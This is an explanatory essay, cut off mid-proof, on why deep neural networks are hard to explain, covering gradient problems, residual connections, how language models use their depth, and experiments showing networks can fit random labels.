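# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain, and why they can fit noise

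## What a deep network is, how it is trained, and what it would mean to explain it

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long sequence of simple numerical steps. The input might be the pixels of a photograph, and the output two probabilities, one for "cat" and one for "dog". A training procedure sets the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, by comparing its outputs on example inputs with the known right answers, so nobody writes the rules that connect input to output. Deep networks recognise images, read medical scans and generate text, and the research field of interpretability tries to explain how they arrive at their results. Researchers have never fully agreed on what the field should aim for. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretable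 models and different accounts of what makes a model interpretable.

### Layers and the steps between them

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and its activations are the inputs to the next layer. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes a network as nested functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))), where each f is a layer and n is the depth. Every layer except the last is a hidden layer. How many layers make a network "deep" is partly a matter of taste. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, sets the threshold at two hidden layers. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a long historical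 survey, reports that experts did not agree on a threshold when they discussed it.

The fixed function at the end of each neuron is the nonlinearity. A common choice is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. It looks like a minor detail, but without it depth would add nothing. Suppose one layer computes h = 2x + 1 and the next computes y = 3h − 4. Substitute the first formula into the second and the result is y = 6x − 1, a single weighted sum that one layer could have computed. The same thing happens at any size. With W for a layer's table of weights and b for its biases,

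W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

and the right-hand side is again one table of weights and one set of biases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives this collapse algebraically. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also checks it by computer: on random data, two linear layers and the single merged layer agreed to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

Adding a ReLU after the first layer makes h = max(0, 2x + 1). For x above −½ the output is still 6x − 1. Below −½, h is zero and the output stays at −4. The graph now bends at x = −½, which no single weighted sum can reproduce. A large ReLU network has many bends, with linear pieces between them. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the network behaves linearly across all inputs that leave the same ReLUs on and the same ones off. With n ReLUs there are at most 2ⁿ such on-off patterns. Many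 never occur, but a hundred ReLUs allow up to about 10³⁰, each with its own linear formula. Any one of these formulas is easy to read but does little to explain what the network does in general.

### Training

Training requires a measure of error, such as half the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer, summed over the examples. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving how quickly the error changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, recomputes the gradient, and repeats this many times.

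The standard way to compute the gradient is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers. By the chain rule, if a affects b and b affects c, then the effect of a on c is the effect of a on b multiplied by the effect of b on c. If there are several routes from a to c, the total effect is the sum of the products for each route.

Suppose a network has one neuron per layer, with h = ReLU(w₁x) and y = w₂h. If x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, then h = 2 and y = 6. If the right answer is 5, the output is too high by 1, and the error, half the squared difference, is ½. The gradients are calculated backwards from the output. The error rises at a rate of 1 as y increases. y rises at a rate of h = 2 as w₂ increases, so the gradient for w₂ is 1 × 2 = 2. y rises at a rate of w₂ = 3 as h increases, and h rises at a rate of x = 1 as w₁ increases, so the gradient for w₁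 is 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. Subtracting one hundredth of each gradient changes w₁ to 1.97 and w₂ to 2.98, which lowers the output to about 5.87 and the error to about 0.38.

Backpropagation reduces computation by reusing each result at the next layer down. Hanada notes that for a network with a million weights, changing the weights one at a time to see what happens would take about a million runs, while backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass. But the gradient for an early weight contains a factor for every later layer, and in a very deep network the product of these factors can shrink almost to zero.

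### Fitting the data and learning from it

A low error on the training examples shows only that the network fits those examples. Users want it to generalise, which means performing well on data that played no part in training. Developers estimate this by holding back some examples as a test set. A model can fit its training data well and still generalise poorly. Hanada's simplest illustration uses six points scattered around the curve y = x². A polynomial of degree five has six adjustable coefficients, so it can pass through all six points exactly, but outside their range it swings far from the curve. The polynomial has fitted the scatter as well as the trend, which is called overfitting.

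How badly a model can overfit depends on its capacity, meaning the range of functions that it can represent and that training can reach. A well-known theorem shows that, for any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, some set of weights lets a network with a single hidden layer approximate it as closely as one likes. But as Hanada points out, the theorem does not give the number of neurons needed, which may be enormous, or guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights. Researchers therefore needed experiments to find out whether real networks, trained in the ordinary way, can fit labels that carry no information, and they settled the question by training networks on random labels. To fit such labels, a network would have to rely on memorisation, which means fitting the training examples one by one, without a rule that carries over to new ones.

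Meaningless labels are the extreme case. A more common danger is that the network learns a spurious pattern, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. If a collection of pet photographs includes a few white dogs and no white cats, treating white as a sign of a dog lowers the training error, and the network may then call a white cat a dog. In Hanada's other example, only the huskies in a set of pictures stand in snow.

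A test set does not necessarily catch this, because it usually comes from a random split of the same data as the training set and so has the same flaw. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a data set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball would score well on held-out images too. The article also describes a real case, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the records they did die less often, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first might have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. The model had generalised well in the textbook sense. People want explanations partly to find such patterns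 before a model goes into use.

### Who gets the credit

Schmidhuber opens his survey by asking which modifiable components of a learning system are responsible for its success or failure, and what changes to them would improve it. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described this as the credit assignment problem in the early 1960s. His example was a game of chess, where the only feedback on a vast number of internal decisions is a win or a loss at the end. Dividing the credit equally among the decisions works if they are largely independent of one another, but in a hard problem they are not.

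In a neural network, the credit assignment problem is deciding which weights to change during training. This is hard because an early weight affects the output only through the later ones. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2016), a neuroscience paper, describes how the consequences of a change in an early layer depend on the current connections downstream. In the one-neuron-per-layer example above, the gradient for w₁ was 3 because w₂ was 3. If w₂ had been zero, changing w₁ would not have changed the output. Backpropagation handles this dependence well enough to train very large networks, which is why Schmidhuber can describe deep learning as accurate credit assignment across many stages.

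The problem of assigning credit returns after training, when we want to explain which parts of the input or the network were responsible for a particular decision. An attribution gives each input feature a score that is meant to show its share of the credit. Backpropagation doesn't solve this version of the problem, because it gives only the effect of a tiny change in one number while everything else stays fixed. That is enough to choose the next small training step, but explaining a whole decision involves large changes to many numbers at once.

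In a linear model the distinction causes no difficulty. Suppose a model estimates monthly rent as 300 plus 12 for each square metre, plus 150 for a balcony. Its estimate for a flat of 80 square metres with a balcony is 510 higher than for a baseline flat of 50 square metres without one. The extra space accounts for 30 × 12 = 360 of the difference and the balcony for 150. In general, each input's share is its weight times the change in that input, and the shares add up exactly to the total. The shares depend on the baseline, so against a flat of 70 square metres the extra space would account for only 120. But once the baseline is fixed, the division is unambiguous, because an extra square metre adds 12 whether or not the flat has a balcony.

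A nonlinear model offers no such guarantee. The textbook example is "exclusive or", a function of two inputs whose value is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. No linear model can compute it. A network with two hidden neurons can:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

To measure how much each input contributes when both are 1, we can start from a baseline where both are 0 and switch them on one at a time. If x₁ is switched on first, the output rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 when x₂ is switched on, so x₁ gets a score of +1 and x₂ gets −1. If x₂ is switched on first, the scores are swapped. Averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of zero, but that is a convention, and a reader who saw two zeros might conclude that neither input mattered.

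Gradients do not resolve this either, because they change with the input values. A small increase in either input raises the output when both are at 0.4, but lowers it by the same amount when both are at 0.6. Researchers often draw the gradient for each pixel of an image as a heat map. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that such a map is valid only locally, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different one.

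### Seeing every weight

Networks are difficult to explain even when we have full access to them. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight, record every activation for any input, change any part and run it again. Hanada trains a deliberately tiny network to recognise handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of four neurons each and 3,210 adjustable numbers, counting biases. It gets more than 80% of the digits right but fewer than 60% of the fives, and we could not tell why just by reading a printout of all 3,210 numbers.

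Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, millions of weights hold what the network has learned about the world. They argue that someone with the code and the weights has a complete description of every computation, but still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing at the weights.

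Their explanation is that understanding has so far required a compact description, and some tasks may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows of a similarly short set for Go, despite centuries of instruction books. They think object recognition is more like Go, because so much of it consists of facts about particular things. Attempts to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and even those smaller networks were unreadable.

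This is a conjecture, as Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge. They allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for trained networks that would let a programmer write a strong Go player directly, without training a network. Their standard for an explanation is also very high, since it requires an account that could replace the whole network. The answer to a narrower question, such as whether a classifier relies on snow, might be short even if that full account is not.

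There is evidence that size alone does not make a network hard to explain. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes a simulated linear network of 5,000 neurons whose activity stays within six dimensions, so six numbers describe much of its state. Nonlinear networks can become simpler during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network appears only to memorise its examples for a long stretch of training, then abruptly begins to generalise, typically while measures of its internal complexity fall. This suggests that training need not produce an incompressible collection of facts, though it does not show that the networks in everyday use have gone through the same change.

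The same paper describes the study of language models' internals as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on how to interpret them. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic introduces its research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, by saying of these models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about one research team's change of direction, the speaker dismissed the earlier ambition of near-complete reverse engineering as basically useless. In the case he was describing, the method that had worked was the much cruder one of subtracting the activations for one prompt from the activations for another.

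### What would count as an explanation

Some of the disagreement is about what "interpretability" means, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and intermediate step has its own intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Post hoc explanations, such as heat maps or written justifications, give useful information about a decision without necessarily showing how the model reached it.

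Linear models have a clear advantage over deep networks only in algorithmic transparency. A linear model with thousands of inputs is no more simulatable than a small network, and its weights can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. The rent example above therefore makes linear models look somewhat easier to explain than they are. The arithmetic of the shares is always simple, but what a share means depends on which other inputs the modeller included.

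Post hoc explanations carry the greatest risk of error. Lipton complained that researchers had mostly avoided saying what would make such an explanation correct, and sometimes just asked people which explanation they preferred. A method tuned to please its audience can produce plausible but misleading explanations.

This discussion leads to two claims about deep networks, and experiments are relevant to both. The first is that depth makes a network hard to explain, because many nonlinear layers spread responsibility for a result over parts that act jointly. This is too simple, because responsibility is already impossible to divide without a convention in the "exclusive or" network, which has one hidden layer with two neurons. A purely linear network, however, could have a thousand layers and still be equivalent to a single layer. If depth itself makes explanation harder, it must do so by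 compounding the nonlinear steps.

The second claim is that a network's ability to fit almost anything makes explanations of it unreliable. This can confuse two different failures. The network may have learned a spurious pattern, so that a heat map highlighting the snow behind a husky correctly explains a bad classifier. Or the explanation may be wrong, showing a pattern that the network does not use or that does not exist. Because the explanation can look equally convincing in both cases, researchers need a randomised control, in which they repeat the analysis on a network or data set from which they have deliberately removed the supposed pattern.

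## A 56-layer network that trained worse than a 20-layer one

Training a deep network and explaining one are both problems of credit assignment, so depth might make them hard for the same reason. Depth did once make training hard. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) compared networks of 20 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The 56-layer network made more errors on the test images and also on the training images.

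The higher training error rules out overfitting, which produces a low training error. It is also puzzling, because a 56-layer network can do anything a 20-layer network can. It could copy the 20 layers and use the other 36 to pass the result through unchanged. So weights at least as good as the shallow network's existed, but gradient descent did not find them. With 110 layers, the error was above 60%.

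He and colleagues then added residual connections, which carry the input of a pair of layers around the pair and add it to their output:

y = F(x) + x.

Here F is the function the two layers compute. If the best output is the input unchanged, training only has to push the layers' weights towards zero. Without the connection, the layers would have to learn to reproduce their input through a series of ReLUs. The connections have no weights of their own, so a network has the same number of parameters with or without them.

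The team repeated the comparison on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of held-back images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94 | 28.54 |
| With residual connections | 27.88 | 25.03 |

The deeper plain network was slightly worse than the shallower one, and its training error was higher throughout training. With residual connections, the deeper network did better, and a 152-layer version lowered the error further, to 21.43%. On CIFAR-10, a 1,202-layer network reached a training error below 0.1%. Its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the best 110-layer network, and this time He and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting.

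### A product with one factor per layer

The best-known reason for a deep network to train badly was the vanishing gradient. Suppose layer k computes hₖ = φ(Wₖhₖ₋₁), where φ is the nonlinearity and we leave out the biases. By the chain rule, the effect of a tiny change in the input on the output of layer n is

∂hₙ/∂h₀ = Jₙ Jₙ₋₁ … J₂ J₁, with Jₖ = DₖWₖ.

Each J is a matrix, a table of numbers giving the effect of every activation in one layer on every activation in the next. D contains the slopes of the nonlinearity, and W contains the weights. The gradient for an early weight includes the matrices of all the later layers, multiplied together.

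The sigmoid, an older nonlinearity, is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is at most 0.25. In a chain of twenty sigmoid neurons with weights of size one, the gradient therefore shrinks to at most 0.25²⁰, or about 10⁻¹², and the first weight hardly moves. Large weights can instead make the gradient grow. With weights of 8, each factor can be as large as 2, so twenty of them can multiply to 2²⁰, or about a million. Researchers credit Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis and a 1994 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi with identifying these vanishing and exploding gradients.

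By 2015 there were several remedies for vanishing gradients. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1 for positive inputs. Researchers had worked out how large the starting weights should be for signals to keep their size from layer to layer. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values, across a batch of examples, to a standard mean and spread. Kaiming He and colleagues used all of these in their plain networks and thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the deeper networks' higher training error. They had checked that the gradients had a healthy size, and the 34-layer plain network still reached a competitive accuracy. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They guessed that deep plain networks converge at an exponentially low rate, and left the reason to later work.

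They had also written that normalisation and careful starting weights had largely dealt with vanishing and exploding gradients. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (2017) argues that this is too optimistic, because these techniques reduce gradient growth only in some situations and can cause other problems. That may well be right in general, but it does not invalidate the team's check of its own networks.

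### Gradients that come to resemble noise

A gradient can be a reasonable size and still be of little use. Gradient descent works best when gradients at nearby points are similar, and Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that this similarity disappears as networks get deeper. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, gave them random starting weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and the gradient at one input was no guide to the gradient at the next.

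The decay rate comes from counting paths. The gradient in a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from a neuron to the output, and a path contributes only if every neuron along it is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the neurons in a layer, and that any two inputs both switch on a quarter of them. Over L layers, (½)ᴸ of the paths are active for one input and (¼)ᴸ are active for both. The correlation between the two gradients is the second number divided by the first, or (½)ᴸ, which is about 10⁻¹⁵ at 50 layers. With suitable starting weights, the typical size of the gradient stays the same at every depth, so measuring its size would not reveal the loss of correlation.

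Residual connections slow the decay to (¾)ᴸ, which is still exponential and gives a correlation of about 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 50 layers. Adding batch normalisation slows it much more, to roughly 1/(β√L), where β scales down what each layer adds. For a residual network of 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

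Training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and unrelated gradients largely cancel out. Gradients this noisy are also a concern for anyone who uses them to explain a network's decision.

The theorems apply only to networks with random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training. To test how much it matters, they chose starting weights with a method they call "looks linear", which pairs up ReLUs so that the network begins as a linear function, whose gradient is the same everywhere. On CIFAR-10, networks of up to about 200 layers trained this way performed about as well as residual networks, without any residual connections, while ordinary ReLU networks got steadily worse with depth. This is good evidence that shattering matters, but it isn't conclusive. The "looks linear" networks also started from orthogonal weights, which preserve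 the length of a signal, and the networks they were compared with did not, so some of the benefit may have come from the orthogonal weights.

Labatie (2018) also blames the way layers' effects multiply. In plain networks, this multiplication can shrink the signal to a single point or line, or make the network amplify noise. Labatie argues that batch normalisation and residual connections together avoid this multiplication.

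### Paths that skip most of the layers

The algebra of residual connections shows how they do this. Call a few layers together with the connection around them a block. For two blocks the gradient is

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a signal unchanged. Each term on the right is one path, and a path may go through a block or around it. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ paths. The long products may vanish, but the short ones survive.

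Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how much gradient paths of different lengths carry in a 110-layer network with 54 blocks. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all the gradient came along paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. The team then trained a new network using 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, so that the long paths were never used. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that residual connections provide short paths for the gradient rather than preserving it through the full depth of the network.

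Veit and colleagues also deleted layers from networks that had finished training. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer plain network reduced it to guessing. Deleting a single block from the residual network made no noticeable difference, except for a modest loss of accuracy at the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image. Deleting ten blocks raised the error to around 20%, and deleting twenty did severe damage. This is a problem for explaining networks by ablation, which means switching off one part at a time to see what changes. Almost every block looks unimportant by that test, although the network needs most of them.

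The gradual decline led the team to compare the network to an ensemble of shallower networks whose predictions are averaged. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives the idea some support. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to that of 110-layer residual networks with the same number of weights. But the ensemble changes during training. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) found that the paths that matter are mostly shorter than half the network's depth at first and get longer as training goes on. The comparison is also loose because the network's output, unlike its gradient, does not split exactly into paths. A nonlinear block applied to a sum differs from the sum of the block applied to each part.

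### How much of their depth language models use

Most language models are transformers, which have residual connections throughout. Each layer takes a running total, called the residual stream, as input and adds an update to it. In this literature, a "layer" is a whole block containing several weighted sums. Researchers have now asked the same question about these models that Veit and colleagues asked about image classifiers.

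Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, removed single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested what remained on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions. Removing one of the deeper layers usually lowered the score very little. They attribute this to Pre-LN, the common practice of normalising the running total just before each layer reads it. The total grows faster than the updates, so a late update changes it by only a small proportion, and I + J in the algebra above is close to I.

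The evidence for this cause is fairly strong. BERT-Large, an older model that normalises after each layer, showed the opposite pattern, in that some of its early layers were unnecessary. The team also trained two small models that differed only in where they normalise, and the one that normalises after each layer showed the same pattern as BERT-Large. Their remedy, which divides the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ, lowered the training loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

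Late layers still affect the model's predictions, however. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran school mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how the later layers' updates changed. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the layers after it or the model's predictions for later words, but it affected the prediction of the current word about as much as skipping an early layer did. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the probabilities for the next word. This fits the multiple-choice results, because refining the probabilities can leave the most likely answer unchanged.

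They found no sign that the models use more layers on harder problems. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. However, most of the main experiments used only ten problems. Small models that they trained from scratch on mathematics also did use more depth for later steps, so the limit may come from how language models learn as much as from their architecture.

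Other studies have found similar results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the proportion of layers that contribute substantially stays about the same as models grow, and that models trained to reason at length don't use a significantly larger proportion. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) shows in controlled experiments that deeper models use their layers less effectively. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) found that in models trained on protein sequences, too, the work is concentrated in a subset of layers.

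One common piece of evidence for unused depth, that the residual stream hardly changes from one late layer to the next, is weaker than it looks. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how much similarity to expect even if every layer made an unrelated update. Their measure estimates how many distinguishable states the stream passes through. For L layers making unrelated updates, it would equal 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2, because each running total contains all the earlier updates. Fifteen of sixteen models scored lower still, largely because their updates resembled one another. Gahtan and colleagues warn against treating a low score as proof that a model wastes its layers. Their argument weakens the evidence from Sun and colleagues' similarity measurements, but not from their layer-removal tests.

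### Wider streams and deeper stacks

Depth still limits training, but the limits are now far beyond 56 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares methods for training transformers of up to 512 layers. With normalisation after each layer, training broke down at 192 layers and above. With normalisation before each layer (Pre-LN), results stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. With the paper's proposed method, which widens the residual stream, results kept improving until almost 512 layers.

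Hyper-connections also widen the stream, replacing it with several parallel streams that learned matrices mix at every layer. Performance improved, but the old product problem came back. *xHC* (2026) explains that the mixing matrices multiply across layers and can amplify or shrink the signal. If each matrix stretched it by 10%, a hundred of them would make it nearly 14,000 times larger. *mHC* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, restores stability by requiring each matrix to have entries between 0 and 1, with every row and column adding up to 1. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes a simpler version with no mixing. Each stream passes from layer to layer unchanged, as in 2015, and the network learns only how layers read from the streams and write to them.

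These designs helped training but made networks harder to explain, at least with the tools available. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most existing interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not carry over directly to several.

### Training is not explaining

In *Learning credit assignment*, Li and Huang (2020) make the usual argument linking depth to opacity, writing that the "nested non-linear feature" of deep learning makes it very hard to see how so many parameters combine to reach a decision. The history of training gives this argument little support. Vanishing and shattered gradients make good weights hard to find, and researchers have largely overcome these problems, but the weights they find are no easier to interpret. He and colleagues' 34-layer residual network has as many weights as its plain counterpart and is more accurate, but its better accuracy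 does not help explain why it classifies a picture as a cat.

Li and Huang's experiment shows that credit assignment can identify which connections in a network matter without explaining what any of them is for. For each connection, their method learns the probability that it is absent and a range of values for it if it is present, rather than a single value. They applied it to small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Some connections were essential, others were dispensable, and the rest could take a wide range of values. Networks drawn at random from the learned ranges still classified digits accurately.

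Backpropagation has the same limitation. It gives each weight a correction but keeps no record of the reason. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for up to 600,000 steps on batches of 256 images, so each final weight is the result of up to 600,000 corrections, each averaged over 256 images. A complete log would show which images pushed the weight up or down, given the values of all the other weights at that moment, but not whether a picture of a husky had its effect because of the dog's ears or the snow.

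Depth could still make explanation harder if layers jointly compute something that none of them computes alone. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this directly in seven language models. For two layers, they compute the result with both layers, with each one alone and with neither, and then take

both − first only − second only + neither.

Suppose the running total is 1, the first layer adds 2, and the second adds ReLU(total − 2). The first layer alone gives 3, and the second alone leaves the total at 1. Together they give 4, so the joint part is 4 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 1, which neither layer produces alone. For larger groups of layers, the same method removes everything that smaller groups can account for.

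The joint part was small before training, or at the earliest available stage, and grew in every model. In the largest Pythia model in the study, with 6.9 billion parameters, its size relative to the last layer's update rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. This ratio can exceed 1 because the joint part is not a share of the update. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, deleting the joint part damaged the model's predictions more than deleting a random component of the same size. Kim and Lim looked only at neighbouring layers and at models of up to about 7 billion parameters, so the figures may differ in the largest models. An untrained network has as many nonlinear steps as a trained one but little joint computation, so most of that computation develops in training rather than from stacking the steps alone.

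This is consistent with the finding that late layers work largely on their own. Kim and Lim map the joint computation layer by layer in only one model, where it is concentrated in a band of fairly early layers. We would need a convention to divide the credit among those layers, as in the "exclusive or" example. Late layers may be easier to study one at a time, though that doesn't tell us whether their neurons are readable.

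## Networks trained on random labels

Deep networks can fit their training labels perfectly even when the labels have no relation to the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by giving every training image a random label and then training standard image classifiers in the usual way. A photograph of a ship might be labelled "frog", and each image kept its label throughout training.

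### The experiment

The team trained networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they used small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and so apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They also used fully connected networks, which lack this built-in structure, with one or three hidden layers of 512 neurons each. On ImageNet they used a full-size network, Inception V3.

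"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" reports experiments with true labels and random labels, and three more that kept the true labels but changed the images. The "shuffled pixels" experiment applied one random rearrangement of the pixels to every image, which destroys edges and shapes but keeps the information. The "random pixels" experiment used a different random rearrangement for each image. The "Gaussian" experiment replaced the images with pixels drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the originals.

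The networks fitted the training set in all of these conditions, with no change to the learning rate or other settings. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. Small Inception began to fit the noise images sooner than it did the randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier for the network to assign them arbitrary labels.

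The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with regularisation off. Guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 | 85.75 | 100.00 | 9.78 |
| The same without batch normalisation | 1.65 | 82.00 | 100.00 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 | 52.39 | 100.00 | 10.48 |
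| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet with random labels. The researchers had not adjusted any settings for the random labels and thought some tuning might raise this to 100%. Test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes.

The networks also fitted every training set perfectly when only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomised. The test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing. A network can therefore learn what remains of the real relationship between images and labels while memorising the exceptions.

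### Switching regularisation on and off

Regularisation refers to measures against overfitting. Weight decay penalises large weights, dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images, such as cropped or mirrored ones. If networks generalised because of these measures, removing them should ruin performance on real data, and applying them should stop a network from fitting noise.

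Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. With true labels on ImageNet, Inception V3 had a test accuracy of 77.84% with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 72.95% with augmentation alone and 59.80% with none of them. The loss of 18 percentage points is large, but 59.80% is still about 600 times the accuracy of guessing. With random labels, the same network reached 91.18% training accuracy despite dropout and weight decay. On CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but small Inception still fitted them with 100% training accuracy.

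### Why bounds on the class of functions fail

Statistical learning theory seeks guarantees that a model's error on new data will be close to its training error. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain the classical approach, which looks at the whole class of functions that a learner might choose from. The guarantee has this form: with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, every function h in the class satisfies

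|training error of h − true error of h| ≤ ε.

Here ε decreases with the size of the sample and increases with the capacity of the class. It does not depend on the labels, because the guarantee has to hold for any source of data.

One measure of capacity is Rademacher complexity. Assign +1 or −1 to each training input by tossing a coin, find the function in the class that matches the tosses best, and average the result over many rounds of tossing:

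R = E[ maxₕ (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where σᵢ is the toss for input xᵢ and h(xᵢ) is between −1 and +1. If the class can match any sequence of tosses, R is 1, its highest possible value. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this is very nearly the experiment they ran. Their networks fit random labels, so R should be close to 1, and the bound becomes useless.

The table shows how useless such a bound is. Trained on random labels, small Inception had a training error of zero and a true error of about 90%. To cover this case, a bound on the gap between training and true error needs an ε of at least 0.9. The same ε applies when the labels are true, so the bound guarantees only an error below 90% for the network trained on them, which is no better than guessing. That network's actual test error was about 14%.

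Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the experiment also rules out the idea that gradient descent reaches only a small, low-capacity part of the class, because gradient descent did reach the functions that fit the noise. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a learning algorithm's result can change when one training example changes, have the same problem because they also ignore the labels.

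### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the ability to fit arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. Take any n different points, each a list of d numbers, and any n labels. There is a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that gives every point exactly its label. The network computes

c(z) = w₁ ReLU(a·z − b₁) + … + wₙ ReLU(a·z − bₙ).

All n hidden neurons share d input weights, a, so each receives only a single number, the projection a·z of the point z. Each neuron has its own threshold b and output weight w, so the network has d + 2n weights in total.

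The proof starts by choosing a so that no two points have the same projection. Two points zᵢ and zₖ share a projection only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. Each pair of points thus rules out one flat slice of the possible choices of a, and a finite number of slices cannot fill the whole space. Number the points so that their projections increase, x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. Put b₁ below x₁ and every later threshold bⱼ between xⱼ₋₁ and xⱼ. Neuron j is then off for all the points before point j, and on for point j and those after it. The conditions on the output weights are

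y₁ = w₁(x₁ − b₁),

y₂ = w₁(x₂ − b₁) + w₂(x₂ − b₂),

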